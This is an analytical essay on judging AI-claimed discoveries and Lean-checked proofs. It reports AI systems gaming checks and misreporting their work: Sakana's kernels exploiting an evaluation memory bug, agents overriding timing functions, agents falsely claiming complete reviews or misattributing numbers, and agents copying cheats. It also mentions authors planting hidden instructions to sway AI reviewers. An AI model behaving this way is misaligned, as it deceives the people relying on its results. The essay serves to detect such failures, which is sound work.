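The number of attempts matters more when they all go into one problem. Suppose a model cannot prove a famous conjecture, but each attempt produces a new wrong proof with a 1% chance of passing the check. After one attempt, the chance that the laboratory has a "proof" to announce is 1%. After 100 attempts it is 63%, and after 500 it is over 99%. The likelihood ratio of the news that a proof passed can be as high as 100 if there was one attempt, but it is at most 1.6 if there were 100. So a reader who doesn't know how many attempts were made can't tell strong evidence from almost none.

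OpenAI disclosed this kind of selection in the First Proof challenge, where for some problems it presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment." Selection by a good judge improves the results. But if the judge can't distinguish a correct proof from a merely plausible one, more attempts supply more plausible proofs that could be mistaken for correct ones. OpenAI did not disclose its failures alongside the ten results of August 2026, so eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* proposes a test in which a laboratory commits to a list of open problems beforehand and every failure counts.

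### Why the best score is too good

Many results are scores, such as a program's speed or a classifier's accuracy, rather than yes-or-no answers. A measured score reflects both real quality and luck, so choosing the highest score partly selects for luck.

Suppose a system writes 100 equally fast programs, and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. The best of them will typically look about 12.5% faster than the average from error alone. With 1,000 programs, this apparent lead rises to about 16%. If the programs do differ in speed, some of the winner's lead is real. When real differences and errors contribute equally to the spread of scores, and both follow a bell curve, about half of the lead should disappear on a second measurement. A laboratory can avoid the overstatement by measuring the winner again on data not used to choose it.

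Automated research systems do not always keep test data out of the process of selecting results. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers about them. They took five candidate results from a project and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. This should not have affected the selection, because test data should be used only for the final evaluation. Both systems favored candidates with high test scores, even when their training and validation results were weak. Every number in the resulting paper could be accurate, and the method would still do worse on new data than its reported scores.

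Those systems used older models, but similar behavior has appeared since. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 case study called InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed selection that the task's rules did not allow.

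### Sakana's hundredfold speedup

False announcements can also come from *reward hacking*, in which an AI system satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task. The best-documented example in a discovery claim is from February 2025, when Sakana AI, a startup backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, announced an "AI CUDA Engineer". The system used language models to translate operations from PyTorch, a standard machine learning toolkit, into CUDA kernels, which are small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. It kept the faster versions and recombined them. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch.

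Users on X tried the programs and found that some were slow. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle mistake in the code. He also said that the wildly different results of Sakana's two benchmark runs should have made the company stop and think.

Sakana published a correction within days. In the text, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company thanks a user called main_horse for testing the programs and reports that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. According to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company also acknowledged that language models combined with evolutionary search "can also find ways to trick the verification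 sandbox."

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write such programs, describes a bug that fits this account. It was in KernelBench, the benchmark that supplied Sakana's tasks, and it worked as follows:

1. The evaluation ran a trusted reference program, which wrote the correct answer into the computer's memory.
2. It then ran the new program, which received the same piece of memory for its own output.
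3. If the new program calculated only part of the answer, the rest of the correct answer was still there from the first step.
4. The evaluation compared the two outputs, found them equal and passed the new program.

A program that skips most of its work runs very fast, so this flaw produced both a correct-looking answer and a very large speedup. The fix was to run the new program first.

Search then made a false announcement more likely. Sakana's archive held about 30,000 programs, according to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that one program in 10,000 is really fifty times faster than PyTorch, and that one in 1,000 exploits a flaw that makes it look that fast. The archive would then contain three real successes and 30 false ones, so 91% of the programs that appeared fifty times faster would be false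 successes. A modest speedup would be more credible, because legitimate optimization often produces one.

Later work supports this suspicion of extreme scores. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter benchmark built by Sakana's own researchers. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), they found that programs could pass the original test with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, for example by storing the right outputs for particular inputs. Other researchers comparing their programs with Sakana's reviewed the fastest entry for each problem, rejected it if it gamed the test and went on to the next.

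The same problem appeared in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer test of the same skill, where the evaluators rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking. The most common trick was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required. In 134 submissions, the agent had overridden functions such as the one that measures elapsed time. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that exploits have since become more complex and involve more steps.

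The precision formula is limited because it treats the false-pass rate as a fixed property of the check, while a system that gets feedback from a check is in effect searching for the check's flaws. A check may catch 99% of honest mistakes and still pass nearly everything a system produces once the system has found a way around it. Laboratories therefore need a final check that the system could not see, alter or train against.

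### Agents' reports on their own work

Sakana's mistake was in a measurement. In other cases the only evidence that an agent did something is the agent's own statement, and such statements are often wrong.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how attackers had used Claude to break into computer systems. The company estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. But it also acknowledged, in a passage quoted by SC Media, that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes "fabricated data". Claude had claimed to hold login credentials that did not work and had presented public information as critical discoveries, so even the attackers could not rely on its reports. For the same reason, records of Claude's actions would be much better evidence for Anthropic's estimate than Claude's own account of what it had achieved.

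Newer measurements show that an agent's claims about its own work can be very unreliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs. They then checked the logs to see whether each agent had opened every file. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it.

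| What happened | Runs | Share of 1,140 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saw something of every file | 366 | 32% |
| It missed files and admitted this | 152 | 13% |
| It missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 19% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of the 774 incomplete runs, or 53%. Even if every agent that did open all the files said so, the claim "I reviewed everything" would be only 1.9 times as likely after a complete review as after an incomplete one (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.53). The claim would therefore raise the probability of a complete review from 32% to at most 47%.

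The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The rates apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it.

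*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs, about 75%, ended with a message that the work was complete. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69% of the false claims overstated success. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". It seems more likely to have failed to check the last step than to have made up its success, but its report would still mislead a reader.

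#### Papers written by agents

Scientific papers give agents more to misreport. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own research. Nine agents each attempted all 15. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 cases the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

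Newer models did much better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of the 15 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents passed on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and a single failed item meant that a paper failed. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. The exact failure rate therefore depends on the judge, though both judges ranked the developers in the same order.

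Much of this is misattribution rather than fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run than the paper said. A check that only looked for each number somewhere in the files would have passed 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. So a company can truthfully say that every figure in a paper came from a real experiment and still have published a false result.

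Agents also leave out facts that would change a reader's opinion. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the test data, which capped the expected accuracy at 70%. Agent Laboratory reported 71%, and its paper did not mention that the agent had evaluated its method on only part of the data.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which followed agents through two research projects, offers evidence on the other side. The agents started with marketable claims but gave them up in favor of negative results, although 7 of the 11 people asked beforehand had expected cherry-picked results. Subagents misreported results five times, and the agent in charge, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents misreport results, but they suggest that misreporting depends partly on how people set up the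 work.

### Checkers that make the same mistake

Double-checking helps only if the checker can notice what the worker missed. In one of the projects that Lee and colleagues examined, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its schedule included only one setting for each. It then wrote a program to confirm that every experiment had run, using the same schedule as the list of experiments. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments were missing, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews. Lee and colleagues found overly lenient self-checking of some kind in 58 of the 64 runs they audited.

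A separate AI reviewer does not share the worker's files, but it may be open to the same kinds of persuasion as every other AI reviewer. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote papers about experiments that never took place. The papers exaggerated gains, compared their method with weak competitors or hid a gap in a proof. Three other OpenAI models reviewed them, with an acceptance threshold based on real conference decisions. With the most successful strategy, 82% of the fabricated papers passed. Even if such a panel accepted every sound paper, its approval would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.82, or about 1.2.

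The reviewers often noticed a problem but still gave the paper an accepting score. A reader should therefore ask for the reviews themselves, since the score may not reflect a serious objection.

Adding reviewers would not have solved the problem. Jiang and colleagues prove that if reviewers' errors are independent, the chance that a panel's verdict differs from the one reviewers would reach on average falls exponentially as the panel grows. A larger panel removes random variation between reviews but keeps any bias the reviewers share.

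Other studies have found such biases. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, compared GPT-5-mini with human reviewers on 1,441 conference papers. Its ratings agreed fairly well with theirs on the better papers but were inflated for the weaker ones, which raises the false-pass rate where false passes do the most harm. *When AI reviews science* (2026) describes authors hiding instructions in their manuscripts to obtain favorable AI reviews, and a single hidden sentence could sway every copy of a reviewer at once.

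Access to the underlying work helps more than another opinion of the paper. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect flawed research, it was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

#### When agents learn to cheat from one another

Independent agents can lose their independence by reading one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. A correct program failed this test, and agents could pass it only with a trick that the instructions forbade. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, and 94% of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted cheated too.

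Rejecting cheats did not stop them from influencing other agents. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheating programs, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

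Suppose that ten agents all report that their programs pass the tests, and that at these rates each would cheat 7% of the time on its own. If they work separately, the chance that all ten cheat is 0.07¹⁰, or about three in a trillion. If they work in sequence, and each one after the first copies an accepted cheat 94% of the time, the chance is 0.07 × 0.94⁹, or about 4%. That is not much below the 7% for a single agent, so the other nine reports add almost no evidence.

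The calculation is only an illustration, since it combines rates from different experiments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and many of them used only GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also worked well in some settings. In one experiment, the number of cheaters fell from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning and to two after a second.

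It is safer to count agents that share a record, a chat or a set of notes as one source, unless someone can show that each reached its conclusion before seeing the others'. Even agents from different developers can copy an error they have all read.

### What announcers gain and lose

A person or company eventually decides whether to announce. Suppose that a true announcement brings a gain G and a false one costs L, and that the announcer gives the claim a probability p. Announcing pays if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that

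p > L / (G + L)

If a false announcement would harm the announcer nine times as much as a true one would help, the announcer is better off waiting until the claim is more than 90% probable. If the harm would be only a quarter of the benefit, a probability just over 20% is enough. A mathematician with a reputation in the field may be closer to the first case, and a startup that needs investors' attention this month may be closer to the second.

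The expected loss from a false announcement also depends on how likely it is to be exposed. Suppose that only one false claim in ten is exposed, and that the rest bring the same gain as true ones. The earlier announcer, who loses nine times as much from exposure as it gains from a true claim, would then break even on false claims on average, so it would benefit from announcing any claim with some chance of being true. A company's concern for its reputation is therefore a strong reason to believe it when it publishes a complete proof or working code, which hostile experts can examine the same day, but a much weaker reason when outsiders cannot test the claim.

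People introduce further errors as they repeat the news, and these errors rarely cancel out, because each person has a reason to prefer the more impressive version. Kevin Weil's deleted post about ten Erdős problems grew out of colleagues' accurate posts in this way. Omissions can mislead as much as wording. Feng and colleagues observe that people who argue that AI accelerates mathematics usually present only the successes and leave out the hours experts spend on wrong answers and on searches for earlier work.

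Despite these incentives, AI companies have a fair record of correcting errors quickly. OpenAI posted its First Proof attempts on February 14, 2026, and by February 20 had announced that its solution to the second problem, which it had thought likely to be correct, was wrong. Google DeepMind published the full count of Aletheia's failures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. The false Erdős announcement also drew public criticism, including from Olson, who called it an "embarrassing blunder" in a Bloomberg column.

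In the most reassuring case, the developer caught the error first. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model in training at the AI company Poolside whose score on a programming benchmark rose 20% over a weekend, enough to put it at the top of the public ranking. The staff were suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped in the same way. They found that the test environments still contained the projects' version history, a record of past changes that can include the solution to a task. Poolside fixed the flaw and published an account of it.

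Quick corrections show that a developer responds to known errors, but not how many errors remain undiscovered. In the Sakana and Erdős cases, outsiders had to point out the mistake, which they could do only because the programs and the list of problems were public.

### Questions to put to an announcer

Most of the quantities in this section are known to the announcer and to nobody else, so the practical course is to ask:

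1. How many problems did the system try, and how many attempts did it make at this one? Include the runs that people abandoned.
2. Who or what picked this result, and by what measure? If it was the best of many scores, ask for a new measurement on data that played no part in the choice.
3. What share of wrong answers does your check let through, and how do you know? If the company has no figure, try several. In the example with 4,000 attempts, a false-pass rate of 5% instead of 1% would lower precision from 91% to 68%.
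4. Could the system see, change or train against the check?
5. Which parts of the announcement rest only on the system's account of its own work? Ask for the logs and code, and trace the main numbers to the runs that produced them.
6. Which people and models checked the result, and what had they read beforehand? Ask to see their objections as well as their verdicts.
7. Did the researchers who did the work approve the wording of the announcement?
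8. What would prove the claim wrong, can an outsider carry out that test today, and where will you publish a correction?

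## Checking a claimed theorem

A theorem is the easiest kind of discovery to check if somebody has written its proof in Lean. But people use "checked in Lean" for anything from a complete proof of the announced result to a proof of something much weaker. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 12, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, set out four questions to ask about such claims. Eight days later, mathematicians had to answer those questions about a claim concerning the Riemann hypothesis.

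| Question | What to read or run | What failure looks like | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the theorem people have in mind? | The statement and every definition it uses | A weaker, different or plainly false theorem | A mathematician who knows Lean and the field |
| Does the code compile? | Lean, on all the files | Error messages, or a computer that runs out of memory | Anyone with a large enough computer |
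| Does the code prove that statement? | A comparison tool and a list of axioms | Gaps, extra assumptions or a redefined term | Anyone with a trusted copy of the statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Several separate proof checkers | A checker rejects a step | Anyone who can run the checkers |

### Does the statement match?

A Lean file contains both a statement and its proof. As the Lean language reference points out, Lean can establish that the proof is valid but not that the statement is the intended one. Somebody has to read the statement to check that it matches the claimed theorem.

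Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is meaningful, but no proof of it will compile.

A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous than one that makes it false, which is fairly harmless because a false statement can't be proved. Suppose somebody accidentally limited Fermat's Last Theorem to odd values of a, b and c. A power of an odd number is odd, and the sum of two odd numbers is even, so the two sides could never be equal and a beginner could prove the theorem. The file would compile, and it could still be titled "Fermat's Last Theorem".

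OpenAI's release of October 2026 had a milder problem. Xena reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results. It published the Lean code that went with each paper, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the code was unfinished. A reader who knows only that one of these papers "comes with Lean code" should allow about a 13% chance that the code does not cover the main result, and can remove most of that doubt by reading the theorem statement in the Lean file.

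It is easier to check that a Lean statement matches a famous conjecture than that it matches a result from an ordinary paper. The mathematician Timothy Chow made this distinction in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion opened by Rute (2025). Experts can agree on a Lean version of a famous conjecture before anybody claims to have proved it. For a lemma in a new preprint, the average referee would find it very hard to tell whether the Lean version matches the original.

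Even a famous theorem can have a long formal statement. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of it in October 2026. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. These include most of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that belong to no larger family. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considered Axiom's proof of the statement the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

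That is good evidence against one kind of mistake. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false, so it couldn't be proved. But if a definition accidentally let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker but still true, and its proof would compile, so somebody still needs to read the 5,600 lines. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, has over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

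A Lean proof can differ from the written proof even when both state exactly the same theorem. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed such a mismatch between the written proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and the Lean proof released with it. When the proofs differ, the Lean code can establish the theorem while the paper contains a mistake, so a reader who wants to build on the paper's method has to check the paper separately.

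### Does the code compile?

To compile a proof, Lean works through all the files, fills in the details of each argument and checks the result. For a short proof, this takes seconds on a laptop. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and when the company asked Buzzard to look at it, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on that machine.

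Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, before running it. Lean code can run other commands while it compiles, so in theory an AI-generated file could delete everything on the machine.

A reader also needs to know which version of Lean to use. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website used Buzzard's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Two no longer compiled under the newest release, although nothing was wrong with their mathematics. More seriously, 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved, even though six proof checkers accepted all 26 files.

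### Does the code prove the statement?

Lean code can compile even when part of the proof is missing. Authors can write "sorry" in place of an argument they have not finished. Lean normally gives a warning, but it is easy to miss in a large project. In 2025 a reader noticed that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a theorem-proving model, relied on a bug in an old version of Lean. When a certain search command failed, that version sometimes filled the gap with "sorry" and gave no warning.

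An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean depends on three standard ones, including the axiom of choice. An author can add others, and these may simply assume the hard part of the proof. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list also includes "sorry", so the command would have exposed the DeepSeek proofs. An extra axiom can be legitimate, since it may stand for a well-known result that nobody has yet proved in Lean. Rute estimates that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

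The list of axioms is not enough if the author is trying to deceive, or if an AI system has found a trick. In 2023 Jannis Limperg used Lean's own programming features to "prove" a false statement in a way the list did not reveal. The Lean reference treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious for this purpose, whatever their authors intended, and recommends a tool called Comparator. It works as follows:

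1. Somebody the reader trusts writes the theorem's statement in a separate "challenge" file, with "sorry" in place of the proof.
2. Comparator compiles the proposed proof inside a sandbox.
3. It exports the finished proof as plain data, which can no longer run commands.
4. Outside the sandbox, it checks every step of the exported proof and compares the theorem with the one in the challenge file.

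According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a pass guarantees that the proof establishes the same statement as the challenge, uses no axioms beyond a permitted list, and passes Lean's proof checker. The guarantee depends on a secure sandbox and a correct checker. It also depends on the challenge file, because the comparison won't catch a mistake there.

### Is the proof valid?

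The *kernel* is the program that does the final check of a proof. Most of Lean turns readable code into a complete formal proof, and bugs there do little harm because the kernel checks the result. A bug in the kernel is much more serious, because if the kernel accepts even one contradiction, an author can use it to prove anything, including the Riemann hypothesis. The few lines that exploit the bug could be anywhere in a file of millions of lines.

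Such bugs are called soundness bugs, and for many years, until 2026, people found very few of them. In August 2026 Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, published two reports, the first about a soundness bug in the kernel and the second about a hunt for more. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in discoveries of bugs in the kernel and in other checkers, because AI models had become very good at finding them. People also began to worry that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, but Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unless somebody had asked it to.

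Lean's developers responded by making it easy to use several kernels. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced in October that Lean would come with four more:

| Kernel | How it differs from the official one |
|---|---|
| nanoda | A separate program in the language Rust |
| lean4lean | A separate program that closely follows the official kernel's design |
| con-leche | A kernel in Lean, with a proof that it accepts no contradiction |
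| con-ron | A Rust translation of con-leche, with a proof that it follows the same method |

Claude wrote the con-leche kernel and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has an interpretation in ordinary set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. This rules out mistakes in the kernel's design, but not in the software that turns the design into a running program. Con-ron guards against those mistakes by relying on Rust's compiler instead of Lean's, since the two are very unlikely to have the same bug.

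Claude wrote both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and con-leche, one of the programs that checked it, so one might doubt that check. But the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. Other people wrote the checkers nanoda and lean4lean, so a fault that Claude planted or overlooked in con-leche would not affect them. Lean4lean is less independent of the official kernel than nanoda is, because it follows the kernel's design and could share a mistake in it.

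### A "Lean proof" that proved something else

Before Alpöge's announcement, a claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean was a reason for doubt. In April 2025 an amateur posted one on the Lean community's chat site, in the discussion *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2025), saying that the code compiled and had no placeholders.

David Loeffler replied within hours that the code failed in three ways. It stated a theorem without proving it. The theorem was also the wrong one. Its claim was that certain numbers on the critical line are zeros of the zeta function, while the Riemann hypothesis is that *all* the zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, are on that line. The code also assumed the hard steps as axioms. Loeffler added that an early line could not have compiled in any version of the software.

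The author posted several revisions that day. One used "admit", which is another word for "sorry". In a later one, the theorem was named as a proof of the hypothesis, but its entire statement was "True". Lean accepts a proof of "True" immediately, since there is nothing to prove, and a theorem's name has no effect on its meaning. Anyone who read only the name and saw that the theorem compiled would have wrongly concluded that the hypothesis had been proved.

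### The Riemann hypothesis, hour by hour

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released 175,187 Lean files. Kai Williams (2026) suggests in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that their 17 million lines are more than all the Lean code people have ever written by hand. The accompanying note was little help to specialists. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one said that it read as if an insane person had written it, and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

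Fortunately, Buzzard's first question was easy to answer. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had examined long before, and Alpöge had used it. In ordinary notation it says:

If ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The negative even numbers are the well-understood exceptions, and the zeta function is undefined at 1. A number theorist can check this statement in about a minute, whereas checking the statement of the classification of finite simple groups could take weeks. Four other theorems in the release extend the result to the related Dirichlet L-functions.

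The next three questions needed computers. Sutherland (2026) recorded the results of his checks at MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* as they came in. The table adds the later milestones.

| Time (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|
| November 20, 16:43 | All 175,187 files compile without errors |
| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel has rechecked every file and rejected none |
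| 19:05 | Nanoda accepts the full exported proof after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | Con-leche accepts it in just over three minutes, and its comparison tool matches all five theorems to the challenge file |
| About 21:55 | Lean4lean has accepted every file |
| 22:05 | The full Comparator run and two slower kernel runs are still going |
| November 21, 13:55 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof |
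| November 26 | A much shorter version passes Comparator with all six kernels |

The five theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib the proof used was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. An altered copy could have changed the meaning of the statement.

Some of the runs in Sutherland's record did not pass. Lean4lean stopped on five files that exceeded its normal step limit, and it accepted them once he raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Neither result was evidence against the theorem, because the checkers had not found a wrong step in the proof.

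Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a wary reader might have doubted an Anthropic product's check of an Anthropic proof. Repeating the checks elsewhere was the best way to address that doubt. By the time of the joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities had heard from dozens of people who had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. A second comparison tool had also found that the theorem matched Mathlib's exactly, and con-ron had accepted the proof.

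The communities did not wait for every run to finish. Maier reports that on the morning of November 22 the official kernel was still checking the full export, and that Buzzard had said he was waiting for Comparator. It was reasonable not to wait, because the official kernel had already accepted each file separately and the remaining runs were unlikely to change anyone's mind. Waiting was also reasonable, since those runs guarded against tampering in a slightly different way.

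Maier mentions a separate result that gave some extra assurance about the statement. Volunteers combined the new proof with an existing Lean proof that the Riemann hypothesis implies Robin's inequality, a classical bound on sums of divisors. The combination passed a full Comparator run. If Mathlib's version of the hypothesis had mistakenly been too weak, Robin's inequality would probably not have followed from it.

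On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, published a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check of it at the University of Waterloo, where Comparator reported after five hours that all six kernels had accepted it. Rubinstein could not use the sandbox on his computers, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

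### How much each check adds

We can use odds to work out the effect of these checks. Before counting the Lean code, the earlier example gave Alpöge's claim odds of 80 to 999 of being right, or a 93% chance of being wrong. The pass rates in the table below are invented. Each is the share of wrong claims that pass a check after passing all the checks above it. We assume that a correct proof passes every check.

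| Check | Share of wrong claims that pass | Chance the claim is wrong before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is Mathlib's own | 1 in 2 | 93% | 86% |
| The code compiles | 1 in 20 | 86% | 24% |
| Comparison tools and the axiom list find no problem | 1 in 20 | 24% | 1.5% |
| Lean's kernel rechecks the proof | 1 in 10 | 1.5% | 0.16% |
| Separately written kernels accept it | 1 in 50 | 0.16% | 0.003% |

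The later rows are worth something only if somebody has read the statement, because any kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Reading the statement appears to add little on its own, since many people whose proofs of the Riemann hypothesis are wrong could copy the right statement from Mathlib.

The last figure is also too optimistic if the checks share a fault. Suppose one wrong claim in 10,000 would pass every check, for example because of an error in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. The final chance that the claim is wrong would then be about 0.13%, some 40 times higher. Further reading of the definitions and tests like the one with Robin's inequality would reduce that chance, but using more kernels would not.

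The first check removes far more of the doubt for an unfamiliar theorem from a large release, because there may be no trusted statement to copy. In November, Xena noted that nobody had systematically run the tests on many of OpenAI's October results. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures, but until somebody runs them, a reader should not give those theorems the same confidence as the Riemann hypothesis.

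### Proofs that people have to read

On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, a second proof appeared that nobody could check by computer. In *Hurried Announcement*, Ravi Vakil (2026), a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis without help from AI. Vakil's Stanford colleague Brian Conrad had been studying the 940-page manuscript for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good."

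Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had contacted him about problems they had found using AI models. According to IANS (2026), he said the problems needed to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Conrad describing the manuscript as "undergoing major revision". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by November 25 Masullo himself was saying that it was far from ready and had a number of problems. The draft is therefore best treated as unfinished. It may still contain good ideas, and the AI-generated objections do not show that it is beyond repair. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who writes as Persiflage (2026) did not take them at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix.

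Long proofs are hard to check by reading because even a small chance of error per page adds up. Suppose each page of a 940-page manuscript has a 0.1% chance of containing a serious mistake. The chance that the manuscript has at least one is 1 − 0.999⁹⁴⁰, or 61%. A reader who catches 90% of such mistakes lowers the chance that one remains to about 9%. A second reader who catches 90% of the rest would lower it to about 1%, but only if the two don't tend to miss the same mistakes. Experts with similar training often skip the same "routine" steps.

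It helps to ask which pages each expert has read, and to focus on the steps that the rest of the proof depends on. An objection should name a specific line so that others can examine it.

#### How one sign error sank three papers

In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. One wrong sign can invalidate a proof because proofs often need two large quantities to cancel. Suppose an argument needs a quantity to be small and calculates it as 1,000 − 998 = 2. If the minus sign should have been a plus, the quantity is 1,998, and every later step that relied on it being small fails.

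The mistake spread because the papers were linked. If a shared construction has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is a 2% chance that all three papers fail together. If each paper had its own construction with the same independent risk, that chance would be 0.0008%. A reader facing a group of papers from the same source should therefore look first for a result that they all use, because checking it once is more useful than checking the last page of each paper.

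None of the three papers had Lean code, according to Xena. Lean would almost certainly have caught the sign error, because a step with the wrong sign does not follow from the step before it. A human reader may miss the error by seeing the expected sign instead of the one on the page.

#### The Yang–Mills committee

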